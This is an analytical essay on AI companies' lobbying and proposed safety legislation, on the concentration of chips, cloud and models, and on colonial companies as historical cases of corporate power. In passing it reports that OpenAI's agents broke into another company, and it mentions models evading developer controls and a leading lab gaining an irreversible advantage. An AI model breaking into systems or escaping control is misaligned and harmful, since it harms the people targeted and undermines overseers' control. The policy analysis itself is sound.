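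Rules that incumbents draft deserve suspicion because incumbents know which details will be cheap for them and expensive for others. But regulators often need their technical knowledge, and Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable. Sacks's claim that Anthropic wrote the draft bill he attacked, if true, is therefore a reason to read the bill closely. Anthropic's authorship would become evidence of capture if the bill imposed duties that did little for safety and that Anthropic could meet cheaply but its rivals could not.

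## What AI companies have asked for and lobbied against

AI companies were trying to shape the law before ChatGPT existed, and Anthropic's draft bill is one of their latest attempts. Their public appeals for regulation have not always matched what they told officials in private or how they responded to bills that had a real chance of passing.

### Lobbying before 2026

OpenAI was already lobbying the European Union for lighter rules in 2022, months before Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. TIME reported in June 2023, citing documents it had obtained, that the company had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. High-risk systems must meet requirements on testing, record-keeping and human oversight, and OpenAI thought these duties should fall on whoever used a model for a risky purpose.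 The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 largely took that approach, though it gave developers of general-purpose models some separate duties.

Critics were not quite right to see this as hypocrisy, because a person can believe both that GPT-3 was harmless and that far stronger models will need a licence. But the position was convenient for OpenAI, since a licence for future models would have placed no burden on it at the time, while the European rules would have applied to a product it was already selling.

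OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have made them liable for catastrophes that reasonable care could have prevented. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. One amendment largely removed the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before anyone had been harmed. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because smaller models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered.

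Most of the largest companies fought SB 1047, which would have been a good opportunity for them if they had wanted rules that only they could afford. Anthropic's conduct is harder to interpret because it accepted the bill only after helping to weaken it.

A year later California passed SB 53, a milder law that makes frontier developers publish safety information and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, while OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it". Legislators had already made large concessions to the bill's opponents. These included dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removing the attorney general's power to adjust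 the definition of a developer, according to a committee analysis, *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025). When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic had said that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

The companies also disagreed about whether states should legislate. OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to protect AI developers from differing state laws. When senators considered a ten-year ban on such laws that summer, Amodei opposed it and called for a national transparency standard, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports.

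The policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly that industry would obtain weak rules or none, and these episodes fit that worry. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems officials consider), and experts in 13 mentioned direct advocacy. SB 53 is a fair example of the outcome they feared, because it became law without the audit requirement.

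### Money in the 2026 elections

The industry's largest political committee, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, and it favours a single national policy over separate state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The two networks opposed each other in the New York primary that Schneier and Sanders described, in which Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, was a candidate.

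Meta put $65 million into its own political groups and then took back $25 million before the November elections, according to a reporter quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The remaining $40 million was still twice Anthropic's February gift. thezvi saw the withdrawal as a sign that opponents of regulation were losing ground. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*, but the result doesn't show how much the AI money mattered, since voters had many other reasons for their choices.

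Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic, too, has increased its lobbying. It spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. It also spent at least $90,000 in California within a year to promote policies that favour data centres. That campaign has nothing to do with safety, and any company that needed a lot of computing power might have run it.

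### What the companies proposed in 2026

In June, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why Anthropic now wanted more than transparency. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law could easily have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview had persuaded him that the risks had arrived. He wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed.

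The accompanying *Advanced AI Framework*, by Anthropic (2026), is more cautious about the power to block models. It would require companies to publish a risk report every six months, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator, but it offers lawmakers a choice of blocking methods. The strongest would let an agency forbid a company from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict one already in use. The weaker ones would make the agency go to court, or let it act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own judgement of the danger.

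OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in the same month. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important requirements, including audits and tests for severe risks, depend on methods that nobody has developed yet. Anthropic's framework has much the same problem, and the company admits in it that there is no mature industry of independent evaluators. A company could promise to obey such a law without knowing what it would have to do to comply.

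Another idea was an industry regulator modelled on FINRA, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. In August, Sacks named Hassabis and Amodei as its backers, in remarks that Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes approvingly. He complained that the "self-regulating" label disguised a government agency that would approve models before release. Someone more worried about corporate power might object instead that the largest laboratories would run the regulator.

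In September, Amodei also asked for government support so that frontier companies in democratic countries could agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, and he said that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman, by contrast, says in Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption or a law before they start giving the public assurances about safety.

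Amodei's essay of 30 November turned his ideas into five principles for legislation, which Diario TI sets out in detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they started training it and when they started using it internally, as well as at release. They would also report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit frontier models. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
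3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, under a system similar to bank supervision.
4. A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before its developer could use it to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could stop a company from training or deploying a model that passed one without matching improvements in safety.

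The waiting period is supposed to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems in a loop with no human involvement. It would also give people time to study the new model. Amodei did not propose values for the capability thresholds, so the fifth principle could be the strictest of the five or require almost nothing.

OpenAI's statement of the same day proposes two principles, with fewer mechanisms for carrying them out. The first is that there should be limits, which can rise over time, on how far superintelligence exceeds people. The second is that a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's most promising metric for these thresholds is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word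 a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of about 8, and lower is better. Companies would have to use the same test text for a fair comparison. Perplexity also doesn't account for the tools and software around a model, which can turn a chatbot into a capable hacker.

OpenAI also said shared standards would keep more careful companies from losing out to less careful ones, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. A company might want that protection because it fears its own models, or because it has slowed down for other reasons and wants its rivals to do the same. Hassabis made a vaguer request that day, endorsing a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, as VandeHei and Allen report.

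### Anthropic's draft bill

The draft Anthropic was showing to congressional offices by October is much weaker than Amodei's November principles. Under it, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to go to a federal judge to block a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

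*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines catastrophic risk using the same figures as the damage threshold, and Anthropic says it took them from California law. Safety advocates objected more strongly to the other conditions. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. He thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does, because it would also stop states from suspending dangerous models themselves. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) collects this and other criticism, some of it from people Anthropic might have expected to be allies, including Bores, whose campaign the Anthropic-funded network had supported.

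Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and better than the FRONTIER Act in places, such as auditors' access to information. But he found it much weaker on emergency shutdowns and on letting officials write new rules, a power that Anthropic, when it endorsed SB 53, had said regulators should have. As an innocent explanation, he suggested that a company the administration had already punished might sensibly fear giving officials a power they could abuse. That fear was reasonable after the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, though it also served the company's commercial interests.

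Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that a power to halt models needed protection against abuse but should not be so hard to use that it never helped. He noted that the draft would let a court stop internal use of a model as well as its release, and promised to revise the section on state laws. In November, Amodei went further, writing in passages quoted by thezvi that a federal bill should mainly set minimum requirements, leaving states free to do more in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. The next version of the bill should help show whether the criticism changed the company's position within six weeks or its chief executive and its lobbyists were asking for different things.

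### Sacks and the 10²⁵ threshold

Sacks attacked the draft for being too strict. He has called the risks that AI could outgrow human control or destroy many jobs "legitimate things to worry about", but he thinks Anthropic exaggerates them to win rules that suit it. In October 2025 he blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging startups. In August 2026 he compared its plans to a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that companies would wait in line for approval of their models while China moved ahead.

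He objects to the draft bill's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which he says is about 100 times below the leading models and would cover companies nowhere near the frontier. Many businesses now adapt small models, often open ones, to a single task. A laboratory that sells one family of models can spread the cost of compliance over all its customers, but a firm with dozens of custom models might have to pay for each.

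The arithmetic supports him on the compute threshold. The training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate a threshold set at the frontier would be 100 times too low in about 2.9 years (5ᵗ = 100). With fourfold growth, it would take 3.3 years. A threshold set at today's frontier of 10²⁷ FLOP would be 100 times too low by late 2029. The same fivefold rate puts the frontier at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2024. If a frontier training run now costs $2 billion, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $20 million at the same price per operation, which many startups could raise.

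But unlike the EU's AI Act, SB 1047, SB 53 and Anthropic's framework all add a financial test, at least for their heavier duties.

| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Financial threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | none |
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | 10²⁶ FLOP | more than $100 million to train the model |
| SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | more than $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties |
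| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | 10²⁵ FLOP | more than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |

Anthropic's framework covers only companies that meet both the compute and the financial test. A startup that trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, earned $300 million and spent $400 million on research would have no duties under it. LeCun's AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion, could be covered before it had any revenue, but only if it spent almost all of it in one year and trained a large enough model. As frontier compute grows, the compute threshold will exclude fewer companies, so the financial test will decide more cases.

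Anthropic says its draft bill represents the framework's proposals. Press accounts of the draft focus on when the government could block a model rather than which developers the bill would cover, so Sacks may have seen a version with a broader definition. If the bill includes the framework's financial test, his claim that it would cover most of Silicon Valley is wrong for the foreseeable future. If it doesn't, he is right, and adding the test would fix the problem.

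The financial threshold can still apply to a fast-growing startup. An Anthropic official told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup with $500 million in revenue, but WIRED replied that competing at the frontier now takes billions of dollars and that a handful of promising startups might soon reach the threshold. Anthropic's position has become more favourable to startups since July 2025, when it suggested a threshold of about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025).

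Companies that adapt open models need separate protection, and SB 53 provides it in a workable form. The text of the law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, counts the computing power used for both the original training run and any later fine-tuning when deciding whether a model is a frontier model. Taken alone, that rule would make almost any model built on a large open one a frontier model. But a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the frontier threshold. A hospital that spends a few thousand dollars adapting an open model is therefore exempt.

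Safety advocates also reply to Sacks that small models can be dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that people can download and customise open models in ways that leave few safeguards. Anthropic also expects in its framework that developers may need less compute to build a dangerous model in future. If so, 10²⁵ FLOP could be a sensible threshold for danger even though it is far below the frontier. But the revenue test that spares startups would then also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Newsom made this complaint about SB 1047, so Anthropic cannot answer both him and Sacks with a threshold based on size.

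*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) would accept that gap. It argues that laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models, because any description of a dangerous model soon goes out of date, and because much of a system's ability now comes from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. This approach would protect nearly all the firms Sacks is worried about. Ramakrishnan called Anthropic's draft "astonishingly bad".

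Sacks's queue comparison also fits some proposals better than others. Under the October draft, companies could release models without permission, and the government would have to persuade a judge to stop a release. Amodei's FAA comparison and his November principles are closer to what Sacks fears, since they would require testing and let regulators block a release. Even then, delay would depend on how many models needed testing and how many testers were available. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) answers that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

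### What the record suggests about motives

A company can fear its product and profit from regulation at the same time, so no test will cleanly separate the sincere companies from the cynical ones. But fear and the desire for profit would lead companies to behave somewhat differently.

| Subject | Self-interest predicts | Sincere concern predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | smaller rivals as well as the leaders | whoever can build a dangerous model |
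| Power to block models | hard to use against the leaders | usable before the harm happens |
| State laws | one lenient federal law replaces them | they stay unless the federal law is stronger |
| Private lobbying | weaker rules than the company asks for in public | the same rules |
| Voluntary restraint | only when it is cheap or brings other benefits | some that helps competitors |

Self-interest doesn't easily explain Anthropic's position on who must comply, because its financial test exempts most of the firms that a cynical company would want to burden. The waiting period would also restrict Anthropic, because Claude writes more than 80% of the code that the company adds to its systems. Other requests are easier to explain by self-interest. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips for China and action against distillation, which lets rivals copy expensive models cheaply. Both measures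 may reduce real dangers, but they would also protect Anthropic's lead.

On blocking powers and state laws, Anthropic's essays are evidence of sincere concern, but its draft bill is evidence of self-interest. The draft is weak evidence for Sacks's theory, though, because making the leading companies hard to stop would not keep startups out. It fits the experts' worry about weak rules much better. OpenAI's record on private lobbying is poor, judging by its lobbying in Europe and its opposition to SB 1047, but both came before the events that it says changed its thinking. Meta has been more consistent, since it fought SB 1047 and then spent heavily on the elections.

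Voluntary restraint should be the best evidence, because it costs companies money that lobbying does not. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and now waits 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on future models, except for safety work. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Google shows no sign of a similar delay and has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

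Anthropic may be giving up less than it appears to, however. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research and development continues during the delay. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models, but only after launching Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants Congress to impose. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day he announced these measures, which suggests that investors were not alarmed, though one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

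Restraint can also help a company recruit and keep employees. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to say so to the companies they turned down. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. A delay may keep these employees from leaving.

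Delaying a model is weaker evidence that a company is sincerely worried if the delay also helps with recruitment and publicity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sincerely worried company would delay a model 60% of the time and a purely commercial one 20% of the time. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely should, after seeing a delay, put the chance of sincerity at 75%. If better recruitment and publicity raised the commercial company's figure to 40%, that chance would be only 60%.

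OpenAI's restraint may likewise be weak evidence of what its executives believe. It says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it also shelved a planned product, GPT-6.1 Astra. But its agents had recently broken into another company, and careful lawyers might have recommended a pause whatever the executives thought. Eight states that are suing OpenAI have since asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards.

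The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* notes that both companies continued to release advanced models after calling for a slower pace. They would say that pacing never meant stopping, which is true, but a promise that allows them to continue is hard to break. Anthropic has said it will postpone training again if its security and alignment work is not good enough by January. A second delay would be much better evidence of its sincerity than the first, because Google would still be releasing models and Anthropic would have new shareholders to satisfy.

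## How concentrated control of AI is

The harm a self-serving AI company could do depends on how much it controls. An AI product needs chips, data centres, a model and users, and different companies lead in each area.

### Chips and data centres

Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's provide most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026). All three companies design their chips but rely mostly on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, to make them, so the supply is more concentrated than their shares suggest. China is a partial exception, because Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power there, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

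Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures capacity by converting each type of AI chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used model. Google alone had about 25%. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rented abroad. Governing Transformative AI claims that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control more than two-thirds of the world's capacity, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates because it would leave almost none of the 71% for Meta and Oracle.

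OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.0 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. These estimates have wide ranges, and DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI capacity at 10% to 15%, which implies that the five together used roughly a third to a half of that capacity.

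When an AI company rents computers, it shares control with their owners. If OpenAI's executives wanted to use its models to dominate everyone else, they would need Microsoft and Oracle to keep the computers running. Google would not need such cooperation, because it designs chips, owns data centres, builds frontier models and already has a huge audience for its products.

### Measuring the cloud market

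Johnson and colleagues used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones. According to Synergy Research Group figures in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

| Company | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | 676 |
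| Microsoft | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 16% | 256 |
| Oracle | 4% | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4% | 16 |
| SpaceX, including xAI | 3% | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | 2% each | 12 in total |
| Twelve others | about 1% each | about 12 in total |

The cloud market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 1,360, excluding the many smaller firms, which would add less than ten points. A market split equally among seven firms would have a slightly higher index. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so the cloud market is below that threshold. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares. If Microsoft and Google combined their cloud businesses, they would add 608 points (2 × 19 × 16) and take the market past 1,800.

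Concentration in the cloud market fell slightly over the past year. The three leaders' combined share rose from 61% to 63% between 2023 and 2025 (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025) and has since returned to 61%. But these figures cover all cloud computing, not just AI. The index also treats Google and Anthropic as ordinary competitors, although Anthropic depends on Google for much of its computing.

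### Models and products

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of language models, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that no model has led for nearly as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since early 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. The count is by model, so it appears to include times when a company replaced its own leading model, which would overstate how often one company overtook another. Still, a year-long lead like GPT-4's now looks difficult to repeat.

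The competition is also mostly American. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, or seven on average, according to Epoch AI. Open-weight models have been closer since January 2026. Epoch AI found that the best of them have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months in that period, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag can be longer for particular skills. It was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

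The price of any given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the cost of matching GPT-3.5 on a standard test dropped from $20 per million tokens (pieces of text) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Customers have many sellers to choose from if last year's abilities are enough for them, but only a few if they need the very best model.

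OpenAI's products have around a billion users, and Google's Gemini app has also reached a billion, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026*. Many people presumably use both, so these numbers don't give market shares, but they rule out a monopoly in chatbots.

### Money and mergers

Four companies expect to spend a total of $720–740 billion on capital equipment and buildings in 2026: Amazon $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, but few other companies could spend even a tenth as much.

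The spending is also straining the companies that can afford it. According to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026), Google, Meta and Amazon all spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter, and the four companies lost $900 billion in market value in one day after reporting their results. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion. Companies that need this much outside money have to keep investors satisfied, which limits their freedom, but investors care about returns and may not object to a company gaining power.

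Venture capital is even more concentrated. KPMG (2026) counted $330.9 billion of venture investment worldwide in the first quarter, across all industries. OpenAI received $122 billion, Anthropic $30.6 billion and xAI $20 billion, together 52% of the total. In the second quarter, the largest deal was Anthropic's $65 billion, out of $227.4 billion invested (KPMG, 2026). These four deals made up about 42% of all venture investment over the half-year. The Chinese developer DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion in the second quarter, enough to keep competing but only about a ninth of Anthropic's sum. Total investment fell to $170.9 billion in the third quarter, and KPMG reported that investors' interest continued to spread beyond the companies that build general-purpose models.

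SpaceX, which had already bought xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a maker of AI tools for programmers, on 14 August (Bloomberg, *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The deal removed an independent company, but it may increase competition among the leading laboratories. SpaceXAI had few business customers and the least computing capacity of the top five laboratories, and Cursor gives it a popular product to challenge OpenAI and Anthropic with.

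Nvidia, which makes chips, expects to complete its $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. Hugging Face runs the website where many developers publish and download open models. The two companies sell different things, so the deal would barely change the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, in either market. The danger is that Nvidia could make models that run on its own chips easier to find or use than those designed for competitors' chips. Nvidia says Hugging Face will continue to support other companies' hardware.

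### What competition authorities have found

The US Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to two unnamed people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. It has also looked into whether Nvidia unfairly offered more AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a startup whose technology it had licensed. The wider investigation began under President Biden, and the department has not announced any findings.

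Authorities have gone further on cloud computing and search. In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power in cloud services, partly because customers found it hard to switch. An American court ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. A year later it banned Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini assistant, because the judge was concerned that Google might extend its dominance to AI.

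In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for AI developers to change cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Together, these findings are good evidence of market power in the older businesses that AI depends on, but the evidence of market power among AI developers is much weaker.

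### Why four months could matter

If every company improves at a steady pace, a rival four months behind stays only slightly behind. The gap could widen if AI began to speed up its own development.

Suppose two laboratories each gain one unit of ability a month, and the leader is four units ahead. The leader's AI then becomes good enough at research to triple its lab's pace. The rival reaches the same level four months later, by which time the leader has gained another 12 units. The rival is still four months behind, but the gap in ability has tripled. If abilities such as hacking improved at the same rate, the leader might have time to do something its rival could not reverse.

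The speed-up might be smaller in practice, because AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as good ideas. OpenAI uses about half its computing capacity for research and development. Rivals can also narrow the gap by distilling the leader's models, hiring its staff or stealing its weights. But they can't distil a model that the leader hasn't released, and public rankings mostly omit such models, so the real lag may be longer than the measured one.

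Running a model requires chips as well as access to its weights. A company with a hundred times as much computing capacity as its rival can run roughly a hundred times as many copies of the same model. Open-weight models therefore spread access to AI capabilities much more evenly than the capacity to use them on a large scale.

### From market share to power over people

The British findings suggest that some cloud companies have pricing power, the ability to charge more than a competitive market would allow. The rise in Google Cloud's operating margin from 23.7% to 36.2% in a year is weaker evidence, because Google says it cannot meet demand for its data centres, and a shortage can raise profits even in a competitive market. The market for models looks more competitive, since prices have fallen and leaders have changed quickly. A company with pricing power can make its customers poorer,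 but they can still vote against it, sue it or do without its product.

AI companies also have some influence over government, as their election spending and the weakening of SB 53 suggest. Myers West argues that the largest technology firms have more economic power than many nations and have shown they are willing to use it to protect their business. But even a small country has powers that companies lack, such as the power to tax, imprison and conscript people. The American government has also shown that it can take an AI company's newest models offline within days. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is close to President Trump, who has disclosed owning Nvidia shares, yet the Justice Department has continued investigating the company. If the department dropped the case, outsiders would struggle to tell whether Nvidia had used its influence or had done nothing illegal.

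Control over what people read and are told depends more directly on a company's share of users. Google puts AI summaries above many of its search results, and people who see one click through to a website on only 8% of visits, according to Business Standard. They are often relying on Google's account of what other people have written. A company can also change what its assistant tells all its users at once. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the change was clumsy. A subtler one might go undetected for much longer, and outside researchers would find it hard to investigate because, as Konwinski points out, universities can barely get access to the most advanced systems. This is strong evidence that AI companies could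 influence public opinion, but it doesn't show that any of them has swung an election or silenced its critics this way.

Coercive power is the ability to make people obey through force or the threat of serious harm. Claim one requires something close to this, because people who can still replace their government and enforce its laws have not lost the ability to govern themselves. There is no public evidence that an AI company has used its models to coerce a population. The closest power these companies have is the ability to cut off a service, which could seriously threaten a government that depends on one company's AI.

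Market share is a poor guide to this kind of power. A company could dominate the sale of office chatbots and have no means of coercing anyone. Anthropic has only 2% of the cloud market, but the hacking ability of its Mythos model apparently worried the White House. A better warning sign would be how much of a government's police, military and administrative work depends on one company's models, and how quickly officials could replace them.

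## What history shows about large differences in power

The fear that AI companies could one day coerce whole populations rests partly on history. In his 2023 essay, Howard claims that large differences in power have led to violence and to the subservience of whole societies, and that violence is the only way to undo those differences. He supports the second claim with a remark by John F. Kennedy but doesn't argue for either in detail. Historians and economists have studied many cases that bear on both.

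### Companies that ruled

The East India Company started in London in 1600 as a trading business. In 1757 its small army, led by Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, mainly because one of the ruler's commanders had secretly agreed to hold back his troops. Eight years later the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It spent much of the money on soldiers, and had around 200,000 by the early 1800s.

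Famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770. Estimates of the death toll range from just over one million to ten million. Drought ruined the harvest, but the East India Company went on collecting taxes. Its governor, Warren Hastings, reported in 1772 that it had raised more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine.

The East India Company's conquest of Bengal gives Howard a very strong example of a company subduing a society. But the company had no overwhelming advantage in 1757. Most of the difference in power came later, and Bengal's own taxes paid for it. A company might therefore need only a modest lead and some local allies, if it could turn that lead into control of a government's revenue.

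The Congo Free State was the personal colony of King Leopold II of Belgium from 1885 to 1908. After the invention of the pneumatic tyre created huge demand for rubber, he gave two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect it in two river basins. He was a majority shareholder. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) describes how the companies obtained the rubber. Each man had to deliver about 4 kg of dried rubber every two weeks, which in one area meant spending ten days out of fourteen in the forest. The companies recruited armed sentries from other parts of the Congo so that the sentries would be willing to hurt the villagers. Sentries whipped or killed men who fell short and held their families for ransom. Soldiers had to turn in a human hand for every bullet they used, to show that they had not wasted ammunition.

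The companies also took over local government. They killed or replaced chiefs who refused to cooperate, and imprisoned others when their villages missed the quota. In July 1902, 44 chiefs were in prison around a single collection post. The companies made it hard for villagers to leave by keeping their own village censuses and holding chiefs responsible for the quotas of men who had gone.

Historians estimate that 10 million people, about half the population, died in the Congo between 1880 and 1920. The figure is uncertain because nobody had counted the population beforehand. It includes deaths from famine and disease, which the rubber quotas made worse by keeping people from their fields.

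To find out whether the concessions still affected people a century later, Lowes and Montero compared people living just inside and just outside the concession borders. A comparison with the rest of the country could have reflected differences that existed before the concessions. Leopold's officials knew little about the interior, so they had used the edges of the river basins as borders, and villages close to either side had been similar in rainfall, soil, disease and exposure to the slave trade. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design. If living conditions change sharply at a border where nothing else does, whatever happened on one side is the likely cause.

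Surveys from 2007 and 2014 showed such a jump. People just inside the old concessions had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside, in a region where the average was five. They also had about 26% less wealth, measured by their possessions, and women and children were shorter for their age. The schooling estimate is imprecise, and the gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.6 years, but people inside the concessions also did worse on wealth and health. Most of the country's other large river basins show smaller differences at their edges, so geography is unlikely to explain the gap.

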